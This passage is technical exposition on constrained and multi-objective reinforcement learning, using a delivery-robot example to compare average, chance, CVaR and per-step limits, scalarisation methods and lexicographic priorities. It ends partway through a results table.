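Builders sometimes deploy a trained policy by always taking its most probable action. For the courier, this means always taking the slow route for a reward of 4, which is safe but wasteful. With a limit of 0.6 near-misses per trip, the best policy takes the fast route on 60% of trips. Always taking the most probable action would then send the robot down the fast route every time, causing 1 near-miss per trip and exceeding the limit.

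### Why the start matters

Suppose road works close the fast route on some days. The robot can see each morning whether the route is open, and the limit of 0.3 applies to the average over all days. Accepting one more near-miss raises the reward by 6 on an open day but by only 4 on a closed day, when the gain comes from the side route, so the robot uses its allowed near-misses on open days first.

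| Share of open days | Best policy on open days | Best policy on closed days | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Fast on 30% of trips | – | 5.8 |
| 50% | Fast on 60% of trips | Always slow | 5.8 |
| 20% | Always fast | Side on 25% of trips | 5.6 |
| 0% | – | Side on 60% of trips | 5.2 |

The robot's best choice on an open day depends on how common open days are. In an ordinary MDP it wouldn't, because one policy is best from every starting state. A policy trained under one mix of starting conditions and deployed under another may stay further below the limit than necessary or exceed it. For example, the policy in the second row causes 0.6 near-misses per trip on a street where the fast route never closes.

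Solving the problem again for each new mix takes a lot of computation. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) offers a check that takes less. The starting distribution appears in the dual program's objective but not in its constraints, so a dual solution for one start gives an upper bound on the optimal value for every other. At a multiplier of 6, the courier's best penalised score is 4 on open and closed days alike. Adding $6\times 0.3$ gives a ceiling of 5.8 for any share of open days. A robot that still meets its limit and whose reward is already close to the ceiling doesn't need a new policy. This bound was the tightest of three in the paper's numerical comparison, but the method gives no lower bound.

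For long-run average cost, however, the best achievable value does not depend on the starting state if the agent can get from any state to any other, because what happens early on does not affect the long-run average. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* also proves that the value is the same from every start.

A policy that is best from the start may not be best from a later state. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, analyse an example by Haviv in which a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states, on average. Half the time, it enters a region where it has no choices and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise, it chooses between an option that pays 10 dollars a step and one that pays 20 but puts it in bad states 10% of the time. Choosing the 20 dollars would raise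 the overall average to 15%, above the limit, so the best policy chooses the 10. But a system that started at this decision should choose the 20, since 10% is below the limit.

Chong and colleagues show that the original policy is still optimal at the decision if the limit there shrinks to 5%, which is what remains after accounting for the danger of the other region. Haviv's objection still applies. Once the system has reached the decision, it can no longer fall into the other region, so it seems odd that a danger it has already escaped should restrict what it does next. Chong and colleagues add that the limit can become unreasonably loose at states the system is unlikely to reach. The courier has the same problem when only 20% of days are open, because it then has a near-miss on every open-day trip.

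The builder can fix this by deciding whom the limit is for. If people on the street care about each kind of day separately, the builder should set a limit of 0.3 for open days and another for closed days. The best policy then takes the fast route on 30% of open-day trips and the side route on 60% of closed-day trips. With equal numbers of each, it earns 5.5 on average, 0.3 less than with a single pooled limit. It also randomises in two states, which is the most that two limits can require.

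### The axioms that limits break

Expected utility theory explains both randomisation and dependence on the start. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that if someone's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, there is a single numerical utility such that they always prefer the gamble with the higher average utility. Using a reward function assumes such preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) shows with a small example that constrained MDPs can violate two of the axioms, independence and continuity, as does the courier example.

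Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a mixture of A with some C to the same mixture of B with C. A limit can violate this. Suppose the limit rules out the fast route, so the slow route is preferred. If each route is then mixed with slow trips, with the route making up 30% of the mixture and slow trips 70%, the slow mixture still earns 4, while the fast mixture earns 5.8 and is within the limit, so the preference reverses.

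Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the 70–30 mix, B the slow route and C the fast route. A alone is better than B, but adding any fast trips to A breaks the limit and makes the result worse than B. So no mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, and continuity fails.

A limit on an average violates the independence axiom, which implies that a random mixture of options can't be better than every option in it and that what might have happened elsewhere doesn't affect a choice. Neither holds under such a limit, because safe trips leave room for risky ones. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) shows that strict priority orders between objectives, which violate only the continuity axiom, still have a deterministic policy that is best from every state.

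A designer therefore cannot write a reward function on the same outcomes that ranks policies the way the limit does. Even the penalised reward at the optimal multiplier ranks them differently.

### How an impossible limit shows itself

A linear program solver reports when no feasible policy exists. Without such a solver, the builder can drop the task reward and train an agent only to minimise the cost. Ding and colleagues note that this is an ordinary MDP, so any standard method applies. If the lowest cost the agent reaches is above the limit, as the courier's would be with the slow route closed, no policy can meet the limit.

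When there are several limits, they have to be checked together. Suppose the company also requires an average reward of at least 6. The courier can meet this with fast trips and the near-miss limit with slow ones, but it can't meet both, because the highest average reward under the near-miss limit is 5.8.

When no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier in the dual problem grows without bound. If the slow route closes, the courier prefers the side route for any multiplier $\lambda$ above 8, and $g(\lambda)=6-0.2\lambda$. This function keeps falling as $\lambda$ grows, so the search for its lowest point never ends.

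A multiplier that keeps rising during training may therefore mean that no policy can meet the limit, or only that the agent hasn't found one that does. Knowing a policy strictly within the limit helps to separate the two cases, because it shows that the limit is achievable and bounds the optimal multiplier. The courier's slow route is such a policy, and it gives a bound of 20. If the multiplier rises past 20, the problem is in the training.

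## Several objectives: weights and strict priorities

To use a constraint, someone has to choose its limit. Suppose the delivery company wants quick deliveries and few near-misses, but its managers can't agree on a near-miss limit of 0.3 or any other number. They could still weight the two objectives, score each outcome with a more complicated formula, rank one objective strictly above the other, or look at the possible trade-offs before deciding. Developers of language models face the same choice when they want a model to be both helpful and harmless.

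Multi-objective reinforcement learning uses separate signals, as a CMDP does, but sets no limits on them. At each step the agent receives a vector of rewards, one for each objective, so a policy has a vector of expected returns. For the courier, the two returns are the average reward and the average number of near-misses, counted negatively so that higher is better.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

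One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of return vectors that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve.

If the courier must take the same route on every trip, its options are slow (4, 0), side (6, −0.5) and fast (10, −1). None of them dominates another, so all three are Pareto-optimal. If it can choose at random, a coin flip between slow and fast dominates the side route, because on average it earns 7 instead of 6 with the same number of near-misses. The Pareto front is then the straight line from slow to fast.

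Linear scalarisation, the simplest way to choose a point on the front, gives each objective a weight and maximises the weighted sum. A convex coverage set is a set of policies that contains a best policy for every choice of weights. For the courier, the slow and fast routes form such a set.

The set doesn't need the side route because no weight makes that route the best choice. As the fixed penalties showed, the weight would have to be both below 4 and above 8. More generally, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* that a weighted sum finds only the ends of a concave front, where the points in the middle fall short of the line between the ends.

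An agent that can randomise loses nothing by using weights. Its achievable returns form a convex set, so every Pareto-optimal policy is best for some weight, although all the mixes tie at the courier's weight of 6. The gap matters if the policy has to be deterministic, for example because residents want to know which street the robot will use, or if people judge each trip separately rather than the average over many trips.

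### Judging each trip or the average

Suppose a parcel arrives on time if the trip's reward is at least 6. An on-time delivery adds 1 to the company's score and a near-miss subtracts 1. The company can score each trip and then average the scores, as it would if customers paid per parcel. Or it can average the rewards and near-misses first and then score those averages, as it would under a contract based only on monthly averages.

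| Policy | Average reward | Near-misses per trip | Average of the trip scores | Score of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fast | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast on a third of trips, otherwise slow | 6 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 |

If the company scores each trip, the side route is best, and mixing slow and fast trips is worth nothing because the slow trips are late and the fast ones have near-misses. If it scores the averages over all trips, the mix is best. Researchers call the first criterion the expected scalarised return and the second the scalarised expected return. The two agree when the score is a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages.

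A formula like this one, which isn't a weighted sum, is a nonlinear scalarisation. The best-known is Tchebycheff (or Chebyshev) scalarisation. It measures how far a policy falls short of the best possible value on each objective, weights the shortfalls and minimises the largest. The courier's best values are a reward of 10 and 0 near-misses, so with weight $k$ on near-misses the robot minimises

$$\max\big(10-J,\;k\,J_C\big).$$

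If the robot has to keep to one route, the slow route scores 6, the side route scores 4 or $0.5k$, whichever is larger, and the fast route scores $k$. The side route therefore has the lowest score for any $k$ between 4 and 12. If the robot can randomise, $k=14$ makes the mix with 30% fast trips the only best policy, which no ordinary weight can do.

Chen and colleagues point out that this method can reach the whole front, whatever its shape, but that the maximum is hard to optimise by gradient descent. It has a kink wherever two weighted shortfalls are equal, which slows convergence. The courier's best mix is at such a kink, since both shortfalls are 4.2 there.

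Nonlinear scoring also complicates tasks with many steps. A weighted sum adds up step by step, so ordinary value functions still work, but under a nonlinear score the best next action can depend on what has happened so far. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev et al., 2025) shows this for a planner that minimises the worst single cost on a journey. Suppose the next step costs 1 and the worst later cost is equally likely to be 0 or 2. A planner that uses only the average later cost, which is 1, expects a worst cost of 1. The true expectation is 1.5, because the worst cost is equally likely to be 1 or 2.

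Adding the worst cost so far to the state solves this. But once the agent has incurred a cost of 2, further steps costing up to 2 do not raise the worst cost, so it may wander forever without reaching its goal. A fixed time horizon prevents this.

### Training for many trade-offs

Without agreed weights, a builder can train policies for many weights and let people choose among the results. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) tested how much of the Pareto front this recovers. In the first task, a submarine looks for treasure, and more valuable treasure is farther away. The front is concave and has ten points, one for each treasure. Shah and Jeewa trained a separate policy for each of 11 pairs of weights, once with weighted sums and once with Chebyshev scalarisation. They compared these policies with Pareto Q-learning, which learns many trade-offs in one run by keeping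 a set of non-dominated value vectors for each action.

| Method | Points found, out of 10 | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 2 | 777.66 |
| Chebyshev | 3 | 779.28 |
| Pareto Q-learning | 9 | 801.82 |
| True front | 10 | 801.84 |

Hypervolume is the size of the region of outcomes that the found points dominate, measured from a fixed poor outcome. It hardly distinguishes the methods here. The weighted sum found a fifth of the points but reached 97% of the true hypervolume, so a high score doesn't mean users have many options.

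The weighted sum found only the nearest treasure (worth 1, after 1 step) and the farthest (worth 18.61 after 8.64 steps, both figures discounted), which correspond to the slow and fast routes. One treasure between them is worth 6.78 and takes 7.46 steps. A submarine that dives for the farthest treasure 85% of the time and the nearest otherwise takes the same number of steps on average but brings back 15.9. Missing the treasures in between is therefore a loss only if the submarine can't randomise or if the result of each dive matters on its own.

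In theory, Chebyshev scalarisation should have found all ten points. It probably fell short because the algorithm applies the formula to the estimated values of individual actions, not to the total returns of whole policies. Shah and Jeewa note that the formula, used this way, is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal policy.

In the second task, an agent collected three kinds of shapes in four rooms, and the true front was unknown. With 64 sets of weights, the weighted sum found 12 points and Chebyshev found 9, according to the results table, though the discussion gives 14 and 11. Most training runs therefore produced a duplicate or nothing useful. Pareto Q-learning couldn't run because it stores values for every state and action, and the task had too many. Both tasks are small grid worlds, so the experiment shows that the failures occur but not how common they are elsewhere.

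Evenly spaced weights are inefficient even if the front has no dents. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that equal steps in the weight usually give unequal steps along the front. The paper studies agents that are penalised for departing from a reference policy, a common way to stabilise training. Suppose the courier's reference policy takes each route equally often. If the penalty for departing from it is a suitable size, the robot takes each route with probability proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, where the score is the reward minus $w$ times the near-misses.

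| Weight $w$ | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-misses per trip | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 3 removes only 0.07 near-misses per trip, while raising it from 5 to 7 removes 0.40. The charge turns the courier's sudden jump into a steep slope, so a weight of about 7 now gives roughly 0.3 near-misses per trip, a rate that no fixed penalty could reliably produce before. However, the robot still takes the side route on 14% of trips and earns 5.67, compared with 5.8 for the best policy at that level of risk.

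Jiang and colleagues train policies at a few weights, measure the distances between their results, and choose new weights that space the results evenly. They report more even coverage than earlier methods with the same amount of training, on simple control tasks and in language model training.

### One policy for every weight

Training a separate network for each set of weights takes more compute as the number of objectives grows. A single policy can instead take the weights as an input, so that a user can change them without retraining. Such policies often behave much the same whatever the weights. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, attribute part of this problem to combining the objectives too early.

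Suppose, for example, that the courier starts by taking the three routes equally often, and the weight on near-misses is 6. The fast route has a reward advantage of 3.33 and a cost advantage of 0.5, which the weight turns into a penalty of 3, leaving 0.33. That is the correct difference at this weight, but the agent estimates both numbers from noisy experience, and the noise doesn't cancel in the same way. In the researchers' own tests, this kind of cancellation reduced the size of the learning signals by 60–65%.

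The method estimates the advantage separately for each objective and limits how far each one can move the policy before applying the weights. A further term in the training objective pushes the policy to behave differently when the weights differ.

After 5 million steps on simulated robots, the new method's hypervolume was about 12% higher than that of the best earlier method on a one-legged hopper, nearly twice as high on a humanoid and about 2.5 times as high on a four-legged robot. Without the term for different behaviour, the humanoid policy collapsed to a single trade-off.

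They gave every method the same number of steps, counting those run in parallel. They report that two of the earlier methods had originally used six to eight times as many steps as their papers stated. The comparison is fair for a fixed number of steps, but those two methods might do better with more. The new method still uses weighted sums, so it couldn't teach the courier to take the side route.

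### Is a single reward enough?

Researchers disagree about whether an agent needs more than one reward. In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh and colleagues proposed that maximising a reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. They argued that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. They regarded multi-objective methods as solutions to special cases and preferred a general solution.

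Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, answered that a single reward can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical, and argued for keeping the objectives separate.

The courier example supports each side on a different point. If the company scores each trip, it needs only a single reward, 1 for an on-time parcel minus 1 for a near-miss, and an ordinary algorithm will find the side route. If it scores the averages, no single reward for each trip can make the mix strictly best, because a mix of routes never earns more reward on average than the best route in it.

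The argument for a vector reward is less clear-cut when safety is a strict requirement. In a known environment, a single reward with a large enough penalty gives the same policy as putting safety first, but the courier's pay rise showed that a penalty can become too small when the rewards change. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that a simple scalar reward may suffice if the environment is known and fixed. The argument for a vector is therefore strongest when the designer must state the goal before knowing where the agent will work or how its users will want to balance the objectives.

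The two papers also partly address different questions. A reward could be enough to produce intelligence without being a good way to specify what an intelligent agent must avoid.

### Putting one objective strictly first

In a lexicographic order, the agent compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. With near-misses ranked first, the courier always takes the slow route and earns 4, and would do so even if a fast trip earned 1,000.

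A limit of 0 also selects the slow route. If that route closes, no remaining route meets the limit, but the strict order still selects the side route.

The mathematics of lexicographic orders goes back to Hausner (1954). He showed that someone whose preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility except continuity still maximises an expected utility, but the utility is a vector, and vectors are compared lexicographically. His theorem doesn't determine how many components the vector needs.

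Shakerinava and colleagues give a condition under which two are enough. Their "Safety First" axiom assumes an outcome so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes an option worse than every safe option. The usual axioms must still hold among the safe outcomes. A safe outcome with utility $r$ then becomes $(0, r)$ and the unsafe outcome becomes $(-1, 0)$. If a near-miss is the unsafe outcome, the courier's routes have these averages:

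- Slow: (0, 4)
- Side: (−0.5, 3), since half the trips give (0, 6) and half give (−1, 0)
- Fast: (−1, 0)

The first number is minus the probability of a near-miss, so the slow route ranks first. The designer never has to decide how bad a near-miss is in units of reward. Adding a fixed penalty for near-misses to the second number doesn't change the ranking, because that number is used only to compare options with the same probability of a near-miss.

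For a task with several steps, they also assume that past events don't affect preferences about the future. Let $e$ be a step that doesn't end the task, $\tau$ the sequence that follows, $r(e)$ the reward of the step and $\gamma(e)$ its discount factor. Then

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\;(1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big).$$

The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the task stays safe. A reward of 10 followed by a 20% risk of disaster therefore counts as 8.

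Under a strict priority order over objectives, some deterministic policy is best from every state if there are finitely many states and actions and every objective has a discount factor below 1. Safety First doesn't discount danger, so this theorem doesn't directly cover it. The conclusion still holds in tasks with a fixed number of steps, because the agent can choose the best action at the last step and work backwards.

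Shakerinava and colleagues also acknowledge that strict priorities suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon. If the slow route carried a one-in-a-million risk of a near-miss, a robot that put safety strictly first would stay in its depot and never deliver anything.

A different axiom, completeness, fails when a person can't compare two options. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) drops this axiom and lets a human judge label two trajectories as incomparable when each is better on some objective. For example, someone who cares about speed and safety would prefer a side trip without a near-miss to a slow trip, but might call that side trip and a fast trip incomparable.

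Developers usually discard such undecided answers. Drago and colleagues treat them as evidence of conflicting objectives and use them to learn a vector of rewards. But no suitable model of the judge gives a convex loss function, so training may converge to a poor fit.

### Training with priorities

Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári brought lexicographic orders into reinforcement learning in 1998. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) developed two families of algorithms and proved that they converge to lexicographically optimal policies. One family learns a critic for each objective. In each state it keeps the actions that are best for the first objective, then the best of those for the second, and so on. This works only if the agent can list its actions. The other family adjusts a neural network policy directly by gradient steps, so it can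 also handle continuous actions such as steering angles.

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LPPG-RL*, replace the thresholds of earlier methods with a geometric rule. Let $g_1,\dots,g_M$ be the gradients of the objectives, in order of priority. Each gradient is the direction in which changing the policy's parameters improves that objective fastest. The algorithm follows the direction $d$ closest to the lowest-priority gradient that doesn't worsen any objective:

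$$\min_d\;\lVert d-g_M\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_i^{\top}d\ge 0\;\text{ for every } i.$$

Suppose the courier's policy has one adjustable number per route and starts by taking all three routes equally often. For the slow, side and fast routes, in that order, the reward gradient is (−0.89, −0.22, 1.11) and the safety gradient is (0.17, 0, −0.17). Following the reward gradient would increase near-misses. The closest direction that doesn't is (0.11, −0.22, 0.11), which makes the slow and fast routes more likely by equal amounts and the side route less likely.

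If the robot keeps following this rule, its reward rises from 6.67 to 7 while its near-misses stay at 0.5 per trip. It ends up choosing the slow and fast routes with equal probability. At that point the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, so the only allowed step is zero and training stops. Each step respected the priorities, but the robot never learned to always take the slow route.

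Qiu and colleagues address this problem by randomly choosing, before each update, how many of the top objectives to consider. For the courier, half the updates would be based only on safety and would push the robot towards the slow route. They tested the method on a simulated map where an agent had to stay inside the boundary, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. The scores below are averages over ten runs of a million steps.

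| Method | Stay on the map | Avoid the obstacle (0 is best) | Reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier projection method | 100 | −19 | 714 |
| Skalse and colleagues' policy method | 100 | −20 | 740 |
| LPPG-RL without random choice of objectives | 100 | −12 | 704 |
| LPPG-RL | 98 | 0 | 427 |

Only the full method avoided the obstacle, and it lost a large part of the goal reward by doing so. The researchers tested this in one small environment that they built, and they say the earlier methods depend heavily on settings that are hard to choose.

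### Why strict priorities need a tolerance

Under a strict priority order, the full method ranks last in the table, because it scored 98 on the first priority and the others scored 100. Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference to leftover exploration noise and count the task as completed. This is sensible, but it means they don't apply the strict order to their own results.

Noise causes the same problem during learning. In the earlier example, two streets have the same 1% risk of a near-miss, but one gives 1 more reward per trip. Because the risks tie, a strict order should select the street with the higher reward. But a robot that estimates the risks might count 9 near-misses on one street and 12 on the other after 1,000 trips on each. It would then choose the first, whatever the reward. The counts match only about 9% of the time, so the robot picks the lower-reward street in about 45%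 of cases. More data makes this slightly worse. After 100,000 trips on each street, the counts match less than 1% of the time, and the robot picks the lower-reward street almost half the time.

The usual remedy is to treat policies as tied on an objective if they are within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best. If $\Pi_i$ is the set of policies still in contention when the agent considers objective $i$, the next set is

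$$\Pi_{i+1}=\big\{\pi\in\Pi_i:\;\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_i}J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)\le\epsilon_i\big\}.$$

With a tolerance of 0.005 near-misses per trip and 100,000 trips on each street, the robot would almost always count the two streets as tied and take the better-paid one.

A tolerance of 0.5 changes the courier's choice much more. The lowest possible cost is 0, so every policy with at most 0.5 near-misses per trip is allowed. The best of these is the coin flip between the slow and fast routes, with a reward of 7. If the robot has to be deterministic, it can't take the fast route, and the side route is best with a reward of 6. The same happens if the algorithm applies the tolerance to each action separately, as methods that filter actions do.

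Small tolerances add up in longer tasks. If the agent can give up $\eta$ at every step, the total discounted loss can reach $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.99$, a total tolerance of 0.5 allows 0.005 per step.

A tolerance is in effect a limit measured from the lowest achievable cost, so someone still has to choose a number. The total cost it allows also changes with the environment. If the slow route closes, the lowest cost becomes 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5 allows 1 near-miss per trip, so the robot takes the fast route every time. A fixed limit of 0.5 would have kept it on the side route.

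## Choosing which quantity to limit

The limit of 0.3 near-misses and the tolerances in the previous section all apply to averages, and a robot can meet a limit on its average and still have bad days. Suppose the courier makes ten trips a day and takes the fast route on a random 30% of them. It averages 3 near-misses a day, as its designer intended, but has more than 3 on 35% of days. On the worst tenth of days, it averages 5.6. If the people on the street can tolerate three near-misses a day but not six, the designer has to limit something other than the average.

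### Five kinds of limit

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode, $c_t$ the cost at step $t$ and $d$ the limit.

- A limit on expected total cost requires $\mathbb{E}[C]\le d$. This is the usual limit in a CMDP, and language model training mostly uses it too.
- A chance constraint requires $\Pr(C>d)\le\delta$, so at most a fraction $\delta$ of episodes may exceed the limit.
- A CVaR limit requires $\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)\le d$, so the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes has to stay within the limit.
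- A per-step limit applies to each step separately. It can bound the average cost of the step, $\mathbb{E}[c_t]\le d_t$, or the cost itself, $\Pr(c_t\le d_t)=1$. Filters that block individual actions enforce the second version.
- An almost-sure limit requires $\Pr(C\le d)=1$, so the total stays within the limit with probability one.

If $F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a fraction $u$ of episodes do not exceed, then

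$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1}F_C^{-1}(u)\,du=\min_{\nu}\Big(\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\nu,0)\big]\Big).$$

The second form is convenient for training, because an algorithm can adjust the number $\nu$ together with the policy. (Some papers use $\alpha$ for the other part of the distribution, so their CVaR at 0.9 is the CVaR at 0.1 here.)

If each trip is an episode, the courier's best policies are these:

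| Limit | Trips on the fast route | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.3 near-misses on average | 30% | 5.8 |
| A near-miss on at most 10% of trips | 10% | 4.6 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% of trips at most 0.3 | 3% | 4.18 |
| No near-miss ever | 0% | 4 |

The CVaR limit allows 3% of trips to be fast because the worst tenth of trips then contains all the near-misses, which make up 0.03/0.1 = 0.3 of that tenth. If 10% of trips were fast, the worst tenth would consist entirely of near-misses.

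The same comparison works for whole days, with a limit of 3 near-misses in ten trips. Suppose the robot doesn't remember what has happened that day and takes the fast route with the same probability on every trip.

| Limit | Trips on the fast route | Reward per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 3 near-misses a day on average | 30% | 5.8 |
| More than 3 on at most 5% of days | 15% | 4.9 |
| CVaR over the worst 10% of days at most 3 | About 10.6% | 4.64 |
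| Never more than 3 | 0% | 4 |

A chance constraint restricts how often the total exceeds the limit, but not by how much. A robot that plans by the day could take the fast route on all ten trips on 5% of days and on three trips on the other days. It would earn about 6 per trip, more than under the average limit, but have ten near-misses on its worst days. The CVaR limit rules this out because the worst tenth of days would average 6.5 near-misses.

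### Making the remaining allowance part of the state

The robot with no memory loses reward because it treats a day with no near-misses like a day with three. If it could count, it would take three fast trips and seven slow ones every day, earning 5.8 per trip and meeting all four daily limits.

State augmentation gives the agent this count. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, do it in three steps:

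1. Add a number $z$ to the state, the remaining cost allowance, which starts at $z_0=d$.
2. After each step, set $z_{t+1}=(z_t-c_t)/\gamma$. Without discounting, this just subtracts the cost.
3. Leave the reward alone while $z$ is at least 0, and replace it with a fixed penalty whenever $z$ is negative.

The result is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the agent. The courier robot starts the day with $z=3$ and reaches 0 after three fast trips. If the penalty starts with the trip that makes $z$ negative, another near-miss would make the robot lose its reward for that trip and every later one, so it takes the slow route for the rest of the day.

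Sootla and colleagues prove that for any finite penalty there is an optimal policy that depends only on the original state and $z$. As the penalty grows, the optimal values approach those of the problem with an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit. A large finite penalty therefore only approximates the almost-sure limit. One policy can also work for many limits if training draws the starting allowance at random.

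*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to softer limits. The method adds the cost so far to the state and leaves the reward unchanged in every episode that stays within the limit. If an episode exceeds the limit, the method subtracts $\lambda$ times its total cost from the reward, including the cost from before it crossed the limit. An ordinary multiplier would also penalize cost in episodes that stay within the limit.

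In their example, two paths each earn 8 at a cost of 5, and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The average cost can be at most 4, and the agent must take each path at least 10% of the time. The agent prefers the third path when $\lambda$ exceeds 2.5 under an ordinary penalty, and when it exceeds 1 under theirs. Once it prefers that path, it earns 4 on average under either penalty. It could earn 5.5 and meet the limit exactly by taking the two costlier paths a combined half of the time. Their penalty changes the agent's preference at a smaller weight, but like the courier's fixed penalties, it can't reliably produce a mix of paths.

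They tested soft actor-critic with this penalty on two navigation tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with average cost limited to 15. It earned more reward than the two baselines that met the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization earned about as much but exceeded the limit. On a road-merging task with a tail constraint, their method was only marginally better than the one specialised method they compared it with. In that test they use "CVaR" to mean the expected excess over the limit, $\mathbb{E}[\max(C-d,0)]$, not the average of the worst tenth.

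### Which limits convert into which

Wachi and colleagues use the remaining allowance to relate seven kinds of limit. CVaR is not among them.

| Limit on | Converts into a limit on | How |
|---|---|---|
| Expected visits to unsafe states | Expected total cost | Charge 1 in unsafe states and 0 elsewhere |
| Expected total cost | Expected cost at each step | Limit each step to the expected remaining allowance |
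| Total cost, with probability one | Cost at each step, with probability one | Limit each step to the actual remaining allowance |
| Cost at each step, fixed limit, with probability one | The same, with a limit that can change | Keep the limit constant |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | Expected cost at each step, without discounting | Approximate only: add up the probabilities for each step |

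A designer cannot set the per-step limits in the second and third rows beforehand, because they depend on what the policy has already done. The survey gives no conversion between limits on averages and limits that hold with probability one.

The approximation in the last row is always on the safe side. If the courier may have a near-miss on at most 30% of days, adding up the probabilities for ten trips limits fast trips to 3%, but then only 26% of days have a near-miss. The exact limit is 3.5%, so the approximation lowers reward by about 0.03 per trip. The loss grows when near-misses tend to occur together, since the sum counts the same day several times.

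Per-step limits make safety easier to guarantee during training. Of the ten algorithms that the survey lists for per-step limits that must hold with probability one, nine guarantee safety during training. Such guarantees are very rare among algorithms that limit expected total cost. But Sootla and colleagues point out that methods from control theory, which account for several of the nine, rely on strong assumptions, such as partial knowledge of the environment or a safe policy to start from.

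### How discounting hides late harm

The second step of Sauté RL divides the remaining allowance by $\gamma$, so any unused allowance grows. At $\gamma=0.99$, an agent that starts with an allowance of 1 and stays safe for 200 steps has about 7.5 left. That is enough for seven crashes in a row, because a crash that late counts only about 0.13 against the original allowance.

Designers usually think in undiscounted counts, such as 25 unsafe steps in an episode of 1,000. At $\gamma=0.99$, the discount factors of a long episode add up to about 100, so a limit of 2.5% of steps becomes a discounted limit of 2.5. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) uses this conversion and assumes that unsafe steps are spread evenly over the episode, but the discounted limit doesn't require this. An agent can stay safe for 367 steps and act unsafely on all the remaining 633 without exceeding 2.5, while three unsafe steps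 at the start would exceed it.

Discounting can also change which route has the lowest total cost. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which five steps with costs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 lead to the goal, while circling forever has a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, the total cost is 15 for reaching the goal and infinite for circling. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 11.4 and 10, so the agent never reaches the goal.

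Algorithms discount costs anyway because discounting keeps their critics stable. In the experiments in *SaFormer* (2023), two earlier methods for training on recorded data became extremely unstable without discounting and produced policies that broke the limit. A compromise is to give the cost its own discount factor, closer to 1. At 0.999, a crash at step 200 counts 0.82 times as much as one at the start. Whatever the factor, the builder should check the finished policy on its undiscounted total cost.

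### Tail limits on simulated robots

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, tested five standard methods that limit average cost. They ran each trained policy for 100 episodes with an average-cost limit of 25, then calculated the mean cost of the ten costliest episodes. On a navigation task called PointGoal1, only Constrained Policy Optimization met the limit, with a mean cost of 19. Its ten costliest episodes averaged 139, and its return was 2.9, while three of the other methods had returns of about 25.

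They then tried stricter constraints on the same task, some of which added the remaining allowance to the state, as in Sauté RL. None of the settings they measured brought the worst tenth within 25. As the penalties grew, the return fell towards zero while the tail stayed above about 130. The theory behind Sauté RL applies when the problem is solved exactly, and training here didn't come close to that. They trained each setting only once, and only four settings used the remaining allowance, so better settings may exist.

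Their method, OQ-SAC, builds on *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Each of its cost critics predicts 16 quantiles of future cost instead of one average, and the policy's penalty uses the mean of the four highest. During data collection, it also shifts actions slightly towards those that could plausibly turn out well. The table compares it with SAC-Lagrangian, which adjusts a multiplier on average cost. Here CVaR is the average over the worst tenth of episodes.

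| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC mean cost | OQ-SAC CVaR | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2,868 | 0 | 0 | 3,255 | 597 |
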